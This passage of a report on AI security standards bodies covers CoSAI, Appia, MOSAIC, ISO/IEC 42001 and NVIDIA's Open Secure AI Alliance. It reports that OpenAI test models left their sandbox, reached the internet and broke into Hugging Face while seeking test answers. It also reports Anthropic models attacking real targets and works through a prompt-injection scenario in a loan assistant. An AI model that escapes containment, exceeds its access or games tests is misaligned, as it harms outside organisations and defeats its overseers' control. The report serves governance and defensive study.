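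Neither host requires members to follow the specifications they help write. The Foundation's charter lets each member design and sell products "in whatever way it chooses", and no member has to offer a product based on the project's work, even if it drafted and voted for the security specification in question. The clause has a legal purpose, since an agreement requiring competitors to sell particular products would raise antitrust questions.

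### Who runs the Coalition

Google announced the Coalition for Secure AI at the Aspen Security Forum in Colorado on 18 July 2024. OASIS Open (2024) named Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as its founding Premier Sponsors, and Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and OpenAI were among the other founders. Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* described the Coalition as promising one set of rigorous security standards that every member would follow, but noted that many of the companies already had their own standards or were writing them. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, stressed at the launch that the Coalition was neither an executive order nor a regulation.

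By September 2025 the Coalition had more than 40 industry partners. Meta also became a Premier Sponsor, according to SalesTechStar's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor*. CoSAI's membership page lists annual fees of $70,000 for a Premier Sponsor, $2,600 to $31,500 for other companies, depending on their size, and $1,300 for a university. Each sponsor, whatever it pays, gets one vote on the governing board, which approves official publications and controls the budget.

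The larger sponsors have more influence on the technical steering committee, which sets the drafting roadmap and oversees releases. The committee's rules, which CoSAI (2024) adopted a month after the launch and later amended, offer a seat to every Premier Sponsor and every founding sponsor. In September 2025 OASIS named ten Premier Sponsors and 13 founding sponsors. Five companies were on both lists, so at least 18 organisations were entitled to a seat. The rules allow non-sponsors at most one seat per workstream, or four in all, so sponsors could outvote everyone else by more than four to one. However, no company may hold two votes, and the committee must choose its representative on the governing board from the non-sponsors.

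The drafting takes place in four workstreams, which CoSAI describes on its GitHub page:

1. **Supply chain security** covers how to establish where a model and its data came from.
2. **Preparing defenders** covers the investments that security teams need as attackers and businesses adopt AI.
3. **Risk governance** covers lists of risks and controls, and ways for a company to assess its own readiness.
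4. **Secure design for agents** covers AI agents and the tools they use.

Anyone can join a workstream, and its leads need not come from a sponsor. Most decisions use lazy consensus, meaning a proposal passes if nobody objects in time. The comment period for major changes is at least seven working days. Lazy consensus keeps work moving, but it favours companies that can pay someone to watch the mailing list. A finished document instead needs a majority vote of the steering committee and then the board's approval.

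Several Premier Sponsors, such as Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler, sell security products. They know a lot about attacks, but they gain if the Coalition advises companies to buy more protection. The frontier developers have the opposite interest when a precaution would slow their own products. A public record lets outsiders look for both kinds of bias, provided they read it.

In its second year, the Coalition added three outside bodies to its steering committee: the AI Alliance, the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities (CoSAI, 2026). They should broaden its discussions, but the sponsors still hold a majority.

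### How Google's framework became joint text

Google published its Secure AI Framework in 2023 to describe how it protects its own AI systems. In September 2025 it donated data from the framework to the Coalition (OASIS Open, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025). The data became the CoSAI Risk Map, which lists the components of an AI system, the risks to each, the controls that reduce those risks and the kinds of organisation responsible. A company worried about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, can look up which components are exposed and which controls apply.

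The map also gives companies a common vocabulary. According to CoSAI's introduction to it, engineers have called the same attack prompt injection, instruction hijacking, prompt hacking and jailbreaking. Two companies that use different names for an attack may not notice they are defending against the same thing.

CoSAI's *Contributing* describes how people can change the text. A contributor raises an idea in public, edits a copy of the files and submits the edit. Maintainers check its technical quality and add it to a development version. Every two weeks, the wider community reviews the accumulated changes before they enter the main text.

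Contributors soon took the joint text beyond Google's original. In October 2025 they replaced a single box for agents and plug-ins with separate components for the agent's reasoning, tools, memory and other parts. In November they added cross-references and other details to 15 risks and eight controls, using what CoSAI (2025) called a "best-effort research methodology". By June 2026 they had also expanded the list of responsible parties from two, the creator and the consumer of a model, to seven. This matters because a company that builds an application on another firm's model is partly a creator and partly a consumer. Some of Google's wording remains, including a passage on why "we created" the original framework.

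The map became harder to use as a standard in one respect. Google's version came with a short self-assessment questionnaire, which the Coalition has archived and replaced with a tool that shows users the risks and controls relevant to their role but deliberately gives no score. The risk governance workstream still aims to produce a scorecard, which would help customers compare suppliers. In April 2026, CoSAI's repository for the map also listed no published releases, so a customer who wanted a supplier to follow the map would have to specify the version by date.

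### Signing models and responding to attacks

OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) describes two other documents that give firms more specific advice.

The first, "Signing ML Artifacts", addresses the danger that someone alters a model between its developer and its user. The Coalition advises firms to adopt digital signatures in three stages:

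1. The developer signs the model. To do this it computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. A customer can then use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed the file.
2. Each firm that modifies the model adds a signature linked to the earlier ones. If a hospital buys a model that a start-up adapted from a larger company's, it can trace both steps.
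3. Firms attach signed statements about the model, for instance about how its developer tested it, and set up automatic rules that reject any model without the required statements.

Signing can reveal tampering, but it does not make a model safe. If a developer signs a dangerous model, the signature shows only that the customer received it unaltered.

The second document, the "AI Incident Response Framework", advises security teams on detecting, containing and recovering from attacks such as data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It includes playbooks (step-by-step instructions for particular kinds of incident) and advice on investigating what an AI agent did. Ordinary incident plans often lack such steps. They may call for restoring a server from a backup, for example, which does not help if the backup contains the poisoned model.

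Neither document is binding. CoSAI had published six major papers by May 2026, including others on agent identity and on dividing responsibility for security between suppliers and customers. All six are guidance rather than OASIS Standards. CoSAI's second-year review reports the number of publications and new participants, but not how many firms sign their models or use the playbooks. On GitHub, 92 users have bookmarked the Risk Map's repository and 35 have copied it, but a firm can use the map without doing either.

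Some of this guidance could become a specification with little extra work. For example, it is easy to check whether a model has a valid signature, and a large customer could refuse models without one. If the Coalition put model signing on the OASIS standards track, it would have to find three users willing to state on record that they use the specification. This is a modest requirement, but it would provide some public evidence of adoption.

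### Three years on an ingredients list

There is a fuller record of open drafting from a Linux Foundation project. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2026) describes how volunteers wrote a specification for an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models and datasets in a system. The specification extends SPDX, a format for listing the components of ordinary software that ISO and the IEC adopted as a standard in 2021. If researchers discover illegal images in a public dataset, a company with such a list can quickly find which of its products depend on that dataset.

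The working group formed in 2021 and met online for an hour a week. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings, and 92 people had taken part, including developers, lawyers, professors and product managers. Anyone could take part, but only 20 people attended more than six meetings, so a small core did much of the work.

The group considered 103 possible fields, items of information such as a dataset's licence or a model's known biases. It kept a field only if it served the purpose of the list, could be represented in the format and had the group's consensus. The study reports a final total of 36 fields, but its figures for the two parts of the specification, 20 for models and 18 for datasets, add up to 38. Only 11 fields are compulsory. During a year of public consultation, members and outsiders proposed 20 changes to the text, and the group accepted 16.

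Much of the disagreement was about how much information to require. Practitioners objected to early drafts that tried to record everything, because most organisations do not keep such detailed records. The group therefore stopped trying to list every possible form of bias and created a single field for biases the developer has already documented. Other participants pressed for changes that served narrow interests or that they could not clearly justify. Some left when their employers' priorities changed, with important tasks unfinished. In response, the group applied its entry criteria strictly and gave a rotating core of members the authority to decide.

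Rajbahadur and colleagues tested the result in four ways:

- **Regulations and ethical standards.** The format could represent 13 of 14 kinds of information that the EU's AI Act requires for registering or testing high-risk systems. It also covered more than 90 per cent of the clauses they examined in a family of ethical standards from the engineering body IEEE.
- **Industry uses.** They extracted 46 requirements from eight earlier studies of problems such as licensing and supply chain risk, and found a place in the format for all of them.
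- **Interviews.** Ten practitioners outside the group described what they would want to know about an AI system, without first seeing the proposed fields. The format covered everything they mentioned except details of configuration and deployment, which the group had put off to a later version.
- **A trial in a company.** A multinational software company found that the format covered everything on its internal ethics and legal checklists. Automated tools could fill in 40 per cent of the fields for models from other suppliers.

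The interviews are the most convincing of the four tests, because the practitioners had no list in front of them to agree with. In the first two tests, project members judged the project's own work, although they also showed the second to outsiders. All four mainly tested whether the format can hold the right information. None measured how many companies complete it or checked whether the entries are true.

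Both gaps are serious. Earlier research found that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, lack a complete model card, a simpler document with a similar purpose. A machine learning engineer at a start-up told interviewers that "we usually deprioritise documentation". A developer that trained a model on pirated books could leave them off the list, and the format would not reveal the omission.

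Open drafting was not obviously faster than the formal route either. The working group needed about three years, from 2021 to April 2024, while Rajbahadur and colleagues give 24 to 36 months as typical for a formal ISO/IEC standard. By then large language models had spread through the software industry, and the new fields did not properly cover components such as prompts and agents. The group is now adding these in the next version. The open process did provide early criticism from likely users. For example, a question from a conference audience led the group to replace free text about energy use with structured values that software can search.

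### Too many standards bodies

Rajbahadur and colleagues acknowledge that their format has credible competitors, such as OWASP's CycloneDX. A supplier whose customers prefer different formats may have to prepare two ingredient lists for the same model. There is similar duplication across AI security. Google said in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that the Coalition would collaborate with the Frontier Model Forum and three other groups, so the field was already crowded in 2024.

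OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* names nine bodies in which the company takes part:

- the Appia Foundation, the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI;
- C2PA, on whose steering committee it sits;
- the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI;
- the consortium led by NIST;
- the Agentic AI Foundation, also at the Linux Foundation;
- the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards;
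- the FIDO Alliance, which develops ways to log in without passwords.

Several of these bodies cover how to assess the risks of an AI system and show that it is secure, though some work on quite different subjects, such as passwordless login or biological weapons. The overlap adds to the advantage of companies with standards departments. It also weakens voluntary rules, because a company that faces three standards on the same subject can adopt the easiest and truthfully say that it follows an industry standard.

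In April 2026 seven organisations formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) to reduce fragmentation in AI security standards. According to the SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), the founders were the Coalition for Secure AI, OWASP, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and SANS itself, which trains security professionals. They plan to share their roadmaps and agree on definitions of basic terms such as safety, security and risk, and do not intend to write another framework.

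SANS says that conflicting guidance leads to security incidents, but its figures do not show this. In its survey, 27 per cent of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their staff's skills. Clearer guidance might help unskilled staff, but the figure does not separate the effect of guidance from that of training or hiring.

MOSAIC's first practical tool is a shared taxonomy on OpenCRE, an open-source platform that links related passages in different standards. A security engineer can start from a topic such as prompt injection and find what each participating body says about it. OWASP's AI Exchange, the project that convened the founding meeting, built the taxonomy and had a trial version online by April. The Coalition's Risk Map also links to guidance from NIST, OWASP and others, which partly duplicates the work of connecting the standards.

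Such a mapping saves readers time and makes contradictions easier to spot, but it cannot resolve them. For example, one standard might require a sandbox for every AI agent while another requires one only for agents with access to private data. OpenCRE can put the two passages side by side, but a company can still choose the weaker rule. The bodies that wrote the standards would have to agree on a common rule, and MOSAIC cannot make them do so.

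## The Appia Foundation and checks against existing standards

On 17 June 2026, the Linux Foundation launched the Appia Foundation, a consortium that writes criteria for checking AI systems against standards that other bodies have published. While MOSAIC's shared taxonomy helps an engineer find the rules on a subject such as prompt injection, Appia's members want to settle how a customer, regulator or insurer can tell whether a supplier has followed those rules.

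### What the standards leave open

Formal AI standards mostly describe what an organisation should manage. If a standard requires a risk assessment but does not specify the tests or a passing result, two competent assessors can examine the same system and disagree, with no way to tell from the standard which is right. According to PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026), standards become useful when someone converts broad objectives into technical requirements, common tests and evidence.

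Nemko Digital (2026), part of a product-testing group and a founding member of Appia, compares AI with construction, where a qualified inspector checks a building against specific criteria and produces evidence that others can rely on, instead of trusting the architect's good intentions. Nemko adds that AI had no such inspection until Appia, which is an exaggeration. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* already help auditors judge evidence about training data, secure development and changes to a model over its life. In the companion *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, auditors check whether a firm's audits explicitly cover its AI functions and how the firm handles misuse of data. These checks mostly concern a firm's records and procedures, and there is much less agreement on how to test what the AI system itself does.

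### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard to which a company can be certified, has the same limitation. ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, published it in 2023, and EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the Estonian standards body, describes it as the first international standard for AI management systems. KPMG (2025) defines an AI management system as the policies, processes and controls that govern how an organisation designs, develops, deploys and uses AI. These include assigning responsibilities, identifying risks and monitoring systems after release.

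According to AI CERTs, a training company with an interest in the demand for certificates, a certificate usually lasts three years, with a yearly follow-up audit. The company lists Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the holders. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard on the competence and consistency of the bodies that issue these certificates (ISO, 2025).

Each certificate applies only to a stated scope. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, obtained one for four services in November 2024, and the first follow-up audit a year later produced no findings. One of the four, Amazon Bedrock, gives customers access to models from several developers. The certificate is evidence that AWS manages Bedrock in an orderly way, but not that every model on it has passed a safety test.

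Suppose a company's policy is that a senior manager must review any model that fails more than 5 per cent of its safety tests. A new model fails 8 per cent. The manager reviews it, decides that the risk is acceptable, records the reasons and approves the release. An auditor would find that the process worked. A customer who sees the certificate usefully learns that the company has someone responsible for such decisions, but does not learn that the model failed 8 per cent of its tests. Bureau Veritas, which sells the certificates, likewise describes them in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* as verification of an organisation's processes.

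OpenAI and Anthropic both had certificates by the time of their hacking incidents in July 2026, so a customer should not read a certificate as a sign that a developer's models are under control. The standard may still be useful, because the certificates may not have covered the activities that went wrong, and there might have been more incidents without certification. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) say in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them.

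A management standard can still reduce harm. Potoski and Prakash found that American plants that joined ISO 14001 spent less time in breach of environmental rules. They could measure this because the government kept its own record of each plant's violations. AI models have no comparable public record, so it is hard to tell whether ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar effect.

AI certification is also still small in scale. *ISO Survey 2025*, from Global ACI, an international accreditation association, reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates to ISO management standards at the end of 2025. The survey covered ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time. Standards for quality, the environment and workplace safety account for about 2.95 million certificates, leaving roughly 330,000 for all other standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and much older ones for subjects such as information security.

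### Two layers of specification

Appia plans to organise its specifications in two layers. The "Requirements and Guidance" layer covers what a standard, law or contract requires, and the "Assessment Enablement" layer covers how an assessor evaluates it.

For example, a hypothetical first-layer rule on prompt injection would require a supplier to make it unlikely that text hidden in a document can take control of its system. The second layer would specify which attacks to try, how many times to try them, which tools the system has during the test and what attack success rate is too high. Two assessors who follow these instructions should get about the same result.

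The specifications are also modular, so each company demonstrates only what relates to its own part of the system. For instance, a firm that sets up an AI recruitment tool does not have to examine how someone else trained the underlying model.

The Appia Foundation calls conformity with its specifications "a technical result, not a legal status", and leaves each jurisdiction to decide under its own laws whether that result satisfies a legal duty. The specifications will be free, though some will refer to ISO standards that a firm may have to obtain separately.

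The Foundation has not decided whether to run its own certification scheme, and has left the question to its steering committee. The decision matters because a scheme's owner can set conditions for assessors and withdraw certificates from firms that stop complying. If Appia publishes only the criteria, any penalty will have to come from customers, insurers or governments.

### A model developer, a software firm and a bank

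Appia's most distinctive idea is **evidence pass-through**. A supplier proves once that its part of a system conforms, and its customers reuse the proof. Suppose a developer sells access to a language model, a software firm builds a loan assistant on it, and a bank uses the assistant to summarise applications and recommend decisions.

The developer shows how it tested the model and how it protects the model from tampering. The software firm relies on this evidence and adds its own evidence about how the assistant handles personal data and how accurately it summarises loan applications. The bank relies on both and adds evidence that its staff review the recommendations, that rejected applicants can appeal, and that the assistant does not treat similar borrowers differently. If the developer has 1,000 such customers, one assessment replaces 1,000 repetitions of the same tests. Most of the customers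 could not do those tests well because they cannot see inside the model.

The saving depends on whether the evidence still describes the system in use. OpenAI argues that an assessment should disclose which system the assessors tested, what tools it had, what software they ran it in, how they tried to draw out its abilities and how they checked the results. These details also help a customer tell when the evidence no longer applies.

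| What changes | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Test results for the old model, and the software firm's accuracy tests | The developer's security procedures, if it has not changed them |
| The software firm trains the model further on loan files | The developer's tests of the model's safeguards, which the training may weaken | Records of the original training data |
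| The bank lets the assistant send email | Any test of attacks in which the assistant could only write summaries | Accuracy tests on loan applications |
| The bank starts using the assistant for mortgages | Accuracy and fairness tests on personal loans | The developer's tests of the unchanged model |
| Attackers discover a new jailbreak | Claims that the model resists known attacks | Everything unrelated to attacks |

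The email case is the most dangerous because nobody has changed the model. Suppose the developer's tests show the model obeying a hidden instruction once in 200 attempts. While the assistant only writes summaries, a successful attack produces an odd summary, which a loan officer may notice. Once the assistant can send email, the same attack can send customers' files to a stranger. An attacker who submits 200 applications, each with an independent 1-in-200 chance, has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The bank can therefore no longer rely on the developer's evidence in the same way, even though it is still accurate.

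Modular assessment can also miss dangers that arise only when the parts are combined. In the example, the software firm gives the assistant access to customers' files and to applications written by strangers, and the bank completes the "lethal trifecta" by adding email. Each company could truthfully show that its own part conforms, even though nobody tested the combination. The airports that handled the Lockerbie bag made a similar mistake when they relied on an inspection at the airport of origin.

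Someone therefore has to assess the whole system, and the bank is the obvious candidate because only it knows how it has set up the assistant. Appia says that each party remains accountable for its own role and use. For this to work, the specifications would need to state which changes invalidate which evidence, and suppliers would have to tell their customers about every such change, which a contract can require.

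In August 2026 the Linux Foundation accepted TRACE, a separate specification for evidence attested by hardware while an AI agent is running. Its supporters include AMD, Intel and Microsoft. This evidence could help a bank confirm that the system in use is the one the assessors tested, but it wouldn't show whether the tests were adequate.

### Who will write the tests

Appia started with 13 members, which it groups by their role in the supply of AI:

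| Interest | Founding members | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and suppliers of models, platforms and chips | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | One assessment that satisfies many customers |
| Industrial and business users | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens | Cheaper proof that AI from suppliers is sound |
| Assessors and compliance firms | Naaia, Nemko | More work checking and documenting AI systems |
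| Insurers | Armilla AI | Better data for setting premiums |

Anthropic, Amazon and Meta have not joined Appia, although all three have belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Mistral, SpaceXAI and all the Chinese developers are also absent. These companies can use the published specifications without joining, but the evidence has to start with the model's developer. If the software firm built its loan assistant on a model whose developer ignores Appia, the firm would have no evidence to pass on to the bank.

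Several members are writing tests that they will also have to take. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each gain from a test that their current models already pass, and gain more if smaller rivals find it expensive. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now campaigns for independent audits, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies "kind of write their own rules". Under Appia, they would write some of those rules jointly, with their customers taking part. This is an improvement, but developers would still have a large say in what counts as safe enough.

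Other members will sell the tests. Nemko expects Appia's specifications to strengthen every part of its AI business, from regulatory advice to trust marks. Assessors gain from long, frequent tests, whether or not the extra work makes anyone safer. They also have a reason to be lenient, because they usually depend on fees from the firms they assess.

Armilla's position is different because an insurer loses money if a system that passed later fails. Suppose it expects 2 in 100 loan assistants to each cause a $5 million loss in a given year, an average of $100,000 per policy. If assistants that pass Appia's tests fail half as often, Armilla can cut its premium by up to $50,000, and the full cut would more than cover an assessment that costs the bank $30,000. If they fail as often as the rest, passing justifies no discount. In the first case, the discount is the kind of reward that would lead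 both firms in the two-firm example to adopt the safety practice.

Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since 1894, began with support from fire insurers. Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, uses this precedent to argue that insurers belong in the consortium, but concedes that AI is harder to insure than electrical goods because it can change after deployment and behave differently from one use to another. Insurers need to know how likely each kind of failure is and how much it would cost, and Dawson says they cannot learn this from benchmark scores or past lawsuits. Until then, a discount for passing the checks would be partly a guess. Insurers also have little financial reason to care about harm for which nobody can claim, or about disasters their policies exclude.

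Appia responds to the charge of self-interest by saying that no single company controls the work. The members write the specifications in working groups open to all of them, the results are public, and the Linux Foundation hosts the work as a neutral party. Dawson adds that insurers find evidence more credible when it is based on criteria from an independent process. The mix of members also helps, because Siemens and Mastercard buy AI as well as sell products that contain it, so they have good reason to object to a test that lets defective models through.

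This is a good answer to the worry that Google or Microsoft will write the rules to suit itself, but it is less convincing about interests that all the members share, such as selling more AI and keeping assessment cheap. Only members can join the working groups, and the Joint Development Foundation's rules, at least as C2PA uses them, open drafts to the public only if the members agree. At launch, the advisory board for universities, governments and civil society was still a plan. Craig Shank, Appia's executive director, said that people whose loans, jobs and schools depend on AI deserve to know that someone has assessed it properly, but none of the 13 founders represents those people.

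### Faster than the European committees?

Supporters of a consortium can point to formal bodies' delays in writing standards for the EU's AI Act. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for the Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The draft of one of the main standards, on quality management for AI, came out only in November 2025, according to a timeline from Nemko Digital.

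The delay matters because these standards have legal weight. Once the Commission has accepted one, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Without a standard, each company must work out what the law requires and hope that the regulator agrees. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses whether a person should get a loan, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start date depend on whether the standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as lending and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Tying the start date to the standards gives any company that dislikes the law a reason not to hurry the drafting.

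Appia does not need countries to vote or the Commission to approve its text, so it should be able to move faster. But a European bank that passed Appia's tests would not be presumed to comply with the Act. The bank might still find the evidence useful when explaining itself to a regulator.

At launch Appia had a white paper and a website, and its members were still drafting the specifications. Nemko Digital gave a timetable for the rest of 2026: a full white paper and detailed specifications in August, a webinar and newsletter in September, and a conference or round table in October and November. Producing detailed specifications within two months of launch would be very quick, since the volunteers who wrote the AI bill of materials needed about three years, but Appia's founders may have done much of the drafting beforehand. By early December there was no clear public sign of the specifications,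 so Appia may have missed its first deadline too.

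## The Open Secure AI Alliance and its incident-sharing proposal

The chip maker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, about six weeks after Appia formed. The alliance was a response to an accident earlier that month, in which AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Eight days after the launch, the alliance's members proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme for reporting such incidents.

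### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models had fewer safeguards than its public products and ran in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were trying to pass the test, and some went looking for the answers on other companies' computers. No human directed them to attack anyone. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

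The warning signs began weeks before the break-in:

- **Late May:** A team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which the test allowed.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents. Staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
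- **5 July:** After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It made repairs and then resumed the tests.
- **9 July:** An agent entered its first outside system, an application that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal.
- **11 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, which contained them on 13 July, according to a timeline from the security company Rescana.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It had also told the police.
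- **19 to 21 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its models to the break-in on 20 July, and told Hugging Face and the public the next day.

Hugging Face caught the intruder within about two days, using AI to pick out real signals from its security logs. OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the break-in to learn that the intruder was its own. Some of its staff had seen the agents' messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were.

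Hugging Face found that the agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no sign that they had tampered with public models. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, doubts that existing state laws on AI incidents cover the event, partly because it caused little financial loss and no injuries.

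On 31 July Anthropic disclosed another such case, in which three of its models attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack spread to a real cybersecurity company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

### The argument for open models

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and needed to work out quickly what the agents had done. It first tried leading models available only through their suppliers' online services, but the suppliers' safety filters blocked the work, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one.

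Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It finished work in hours that would usually take days, and the credentials in the log never left Hugging Face's computers.

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* presented this episode as the main argument for the new body. NVIDIA argued that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves, because a supplier's restrictions can otherwise stop them when speed matters most. It wants closed and open models to coexist.

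The episode is good evidence for a narrower claim, that defenders need a capable model that will not refuse to help them. A closed developer can meet that need by vetting its customers, and OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access. Such a programme does little for a company that did not enrol before an attack, and victims must still send sensitive logs to another firm. Open models therefore keep an advantage. But GLM-5.2 was already available in July, so the case for using it does not settle whether developers should release more powerful models. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

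The main objection to open models is that anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. NVIDIA acknowledges this risk but argues that closed weights do not stop determined attackers. The July incident offers some support for both sides. The models that broke into Hugging Face were closed, so secrecy did not prevent the attack. But afterwards OpenAI could deactivate, encrypt and restrict access to its research model, which nobody can do to a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. OpenAI expects open models to reach similar abilities soon, so keeping the strongest models closed may only give defenders more time to prepare.

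The alliance also tries to influence policy. In its launch statement, NVIDIA urged lawmakers to regard open models as defensive assets and warned against "blanket restrictions" on open frontier systems. Red Hat, which helped draft SAFE, says it signed a Microsoft letter in favour of open weights because of the Hugging Face incident.

As noze's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) points out, NVIDIA sells the chips that AI runs on, so it gains if AI spreads as widely as possible. The criticism carries some weight because noze, a technology firm, strongly favours open models itself. NVIDIA's commercial interest does not make its argument wrong, but the alliance is unlikely ever to advise that a model is too dangerous to release openly.

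### Which developers joined

Reported counts of the founders ranged from about two dozen to more than 40, and noze found 37 on the published list. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Amazon and Visa joined that day. Most members sell software or security products, or use AI in other businesses. Members that develop their own models include Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and SpaceXAI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were still not on NVIDIA's list in late October.

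| | Frontier Model Forum | Coalition for Secure AI | Appia Foundation | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Anthropic** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Google** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Meta** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Microsoft** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **NVIDIA** | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **OpenAI** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company stayed out of the alliance over concern that people would turn open-weight models into weapons, according to The Stack. He called instead for mandatory safety tests for all AI models. At the time of the launch, Google and OpenAI had not explained their absence.

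According to noze, two of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had just signed a public letter in favour of open weights, so the companies do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of openness. All three had also joined NVIDIA in June in Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that helps maintainers of open-source software deal with the many vulnerabilities that AI now finds. They are evidently willing to work with NVIDIA on security, at least in a project that does not campaign for open models.

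Apart from SAFE, members mainly contribute free tools, many of which they had already built. Amazon, for example, contributed Cedar, a language for setting fixed limits on what an agent may do. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, asked how anyone would validate code from so many contributors. The tools may well be useful, but sharing them does not commit any member to use them. SAFE is the part of the alliance's work that most resembles a safety standard.

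### What SAFE would require

The Linux Foundation published the draft for comment on 4 August. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote it with other members. Developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could take part, and government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

Members would have to report three kinds of incident, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026):

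- an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- an AI system breaches confidential information;
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation.

Members would have to report incidents regardless of intent. A member that thought its agent was attacking a simulation would still have to report that the target was real. This rule is sensible because other companies need to know about honest mistakes involving the test environment. The draft also covers "certain near misses", which would probably include an agent that escapes its sandbox and reaches the internet but doesn't enter anyone else's system.

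The draft sets five deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

The 30-day publication deadline allows long delays. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the draft as making publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", so a company facing a lawsuit could cite legal constraints for years.

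Members would also have to preserve records, including the prompts that people gave the agent, a trace of its actions, the tools and credentials it used, and any human approvals. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compared the harness, the software through which a model uses tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Good records are especially important for agents. In the Hugging Face attack, thousands of actions came from temporary environments, and investigators could not have reconstructed those actions without the log.

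SAFE would look for recurring failures in the confidential reports, then publish lessons without identifying the companies involved. These could be tests, detection rules or model configurations that other firms can copy. For agents that accidentally reach real systems, the draft's possible recommendations include blocking all network connections by default, listing the targets an agent may contact, and stopping it automatically when its permitted scope is uncertain, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). An auditor could check rules like these, so SAFE's lessons might eventually supply the precise requirements that much AI guidance lacks.

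The Linux Foundation says the scheme is for learning rather than blame or enforcement, and published accounts of the draft mention no penalty for a member that does not share an incident.

### The July incident on SAFE's clock

The dates of the break-in are a useful test of the deadlines, even though SAFE did not exist in July and OpenAI has not joined the alliance. The results depend heavily on which event the deadlines are counted from.

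| Start of the clock | Report to SAFE due | Public report due | Repair update due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, OpenAI receives an alert | 2 July | 27 July | 25 September |
| 5 July, OpenAI opens a security incident | 9 July | 4 August | 3 October |
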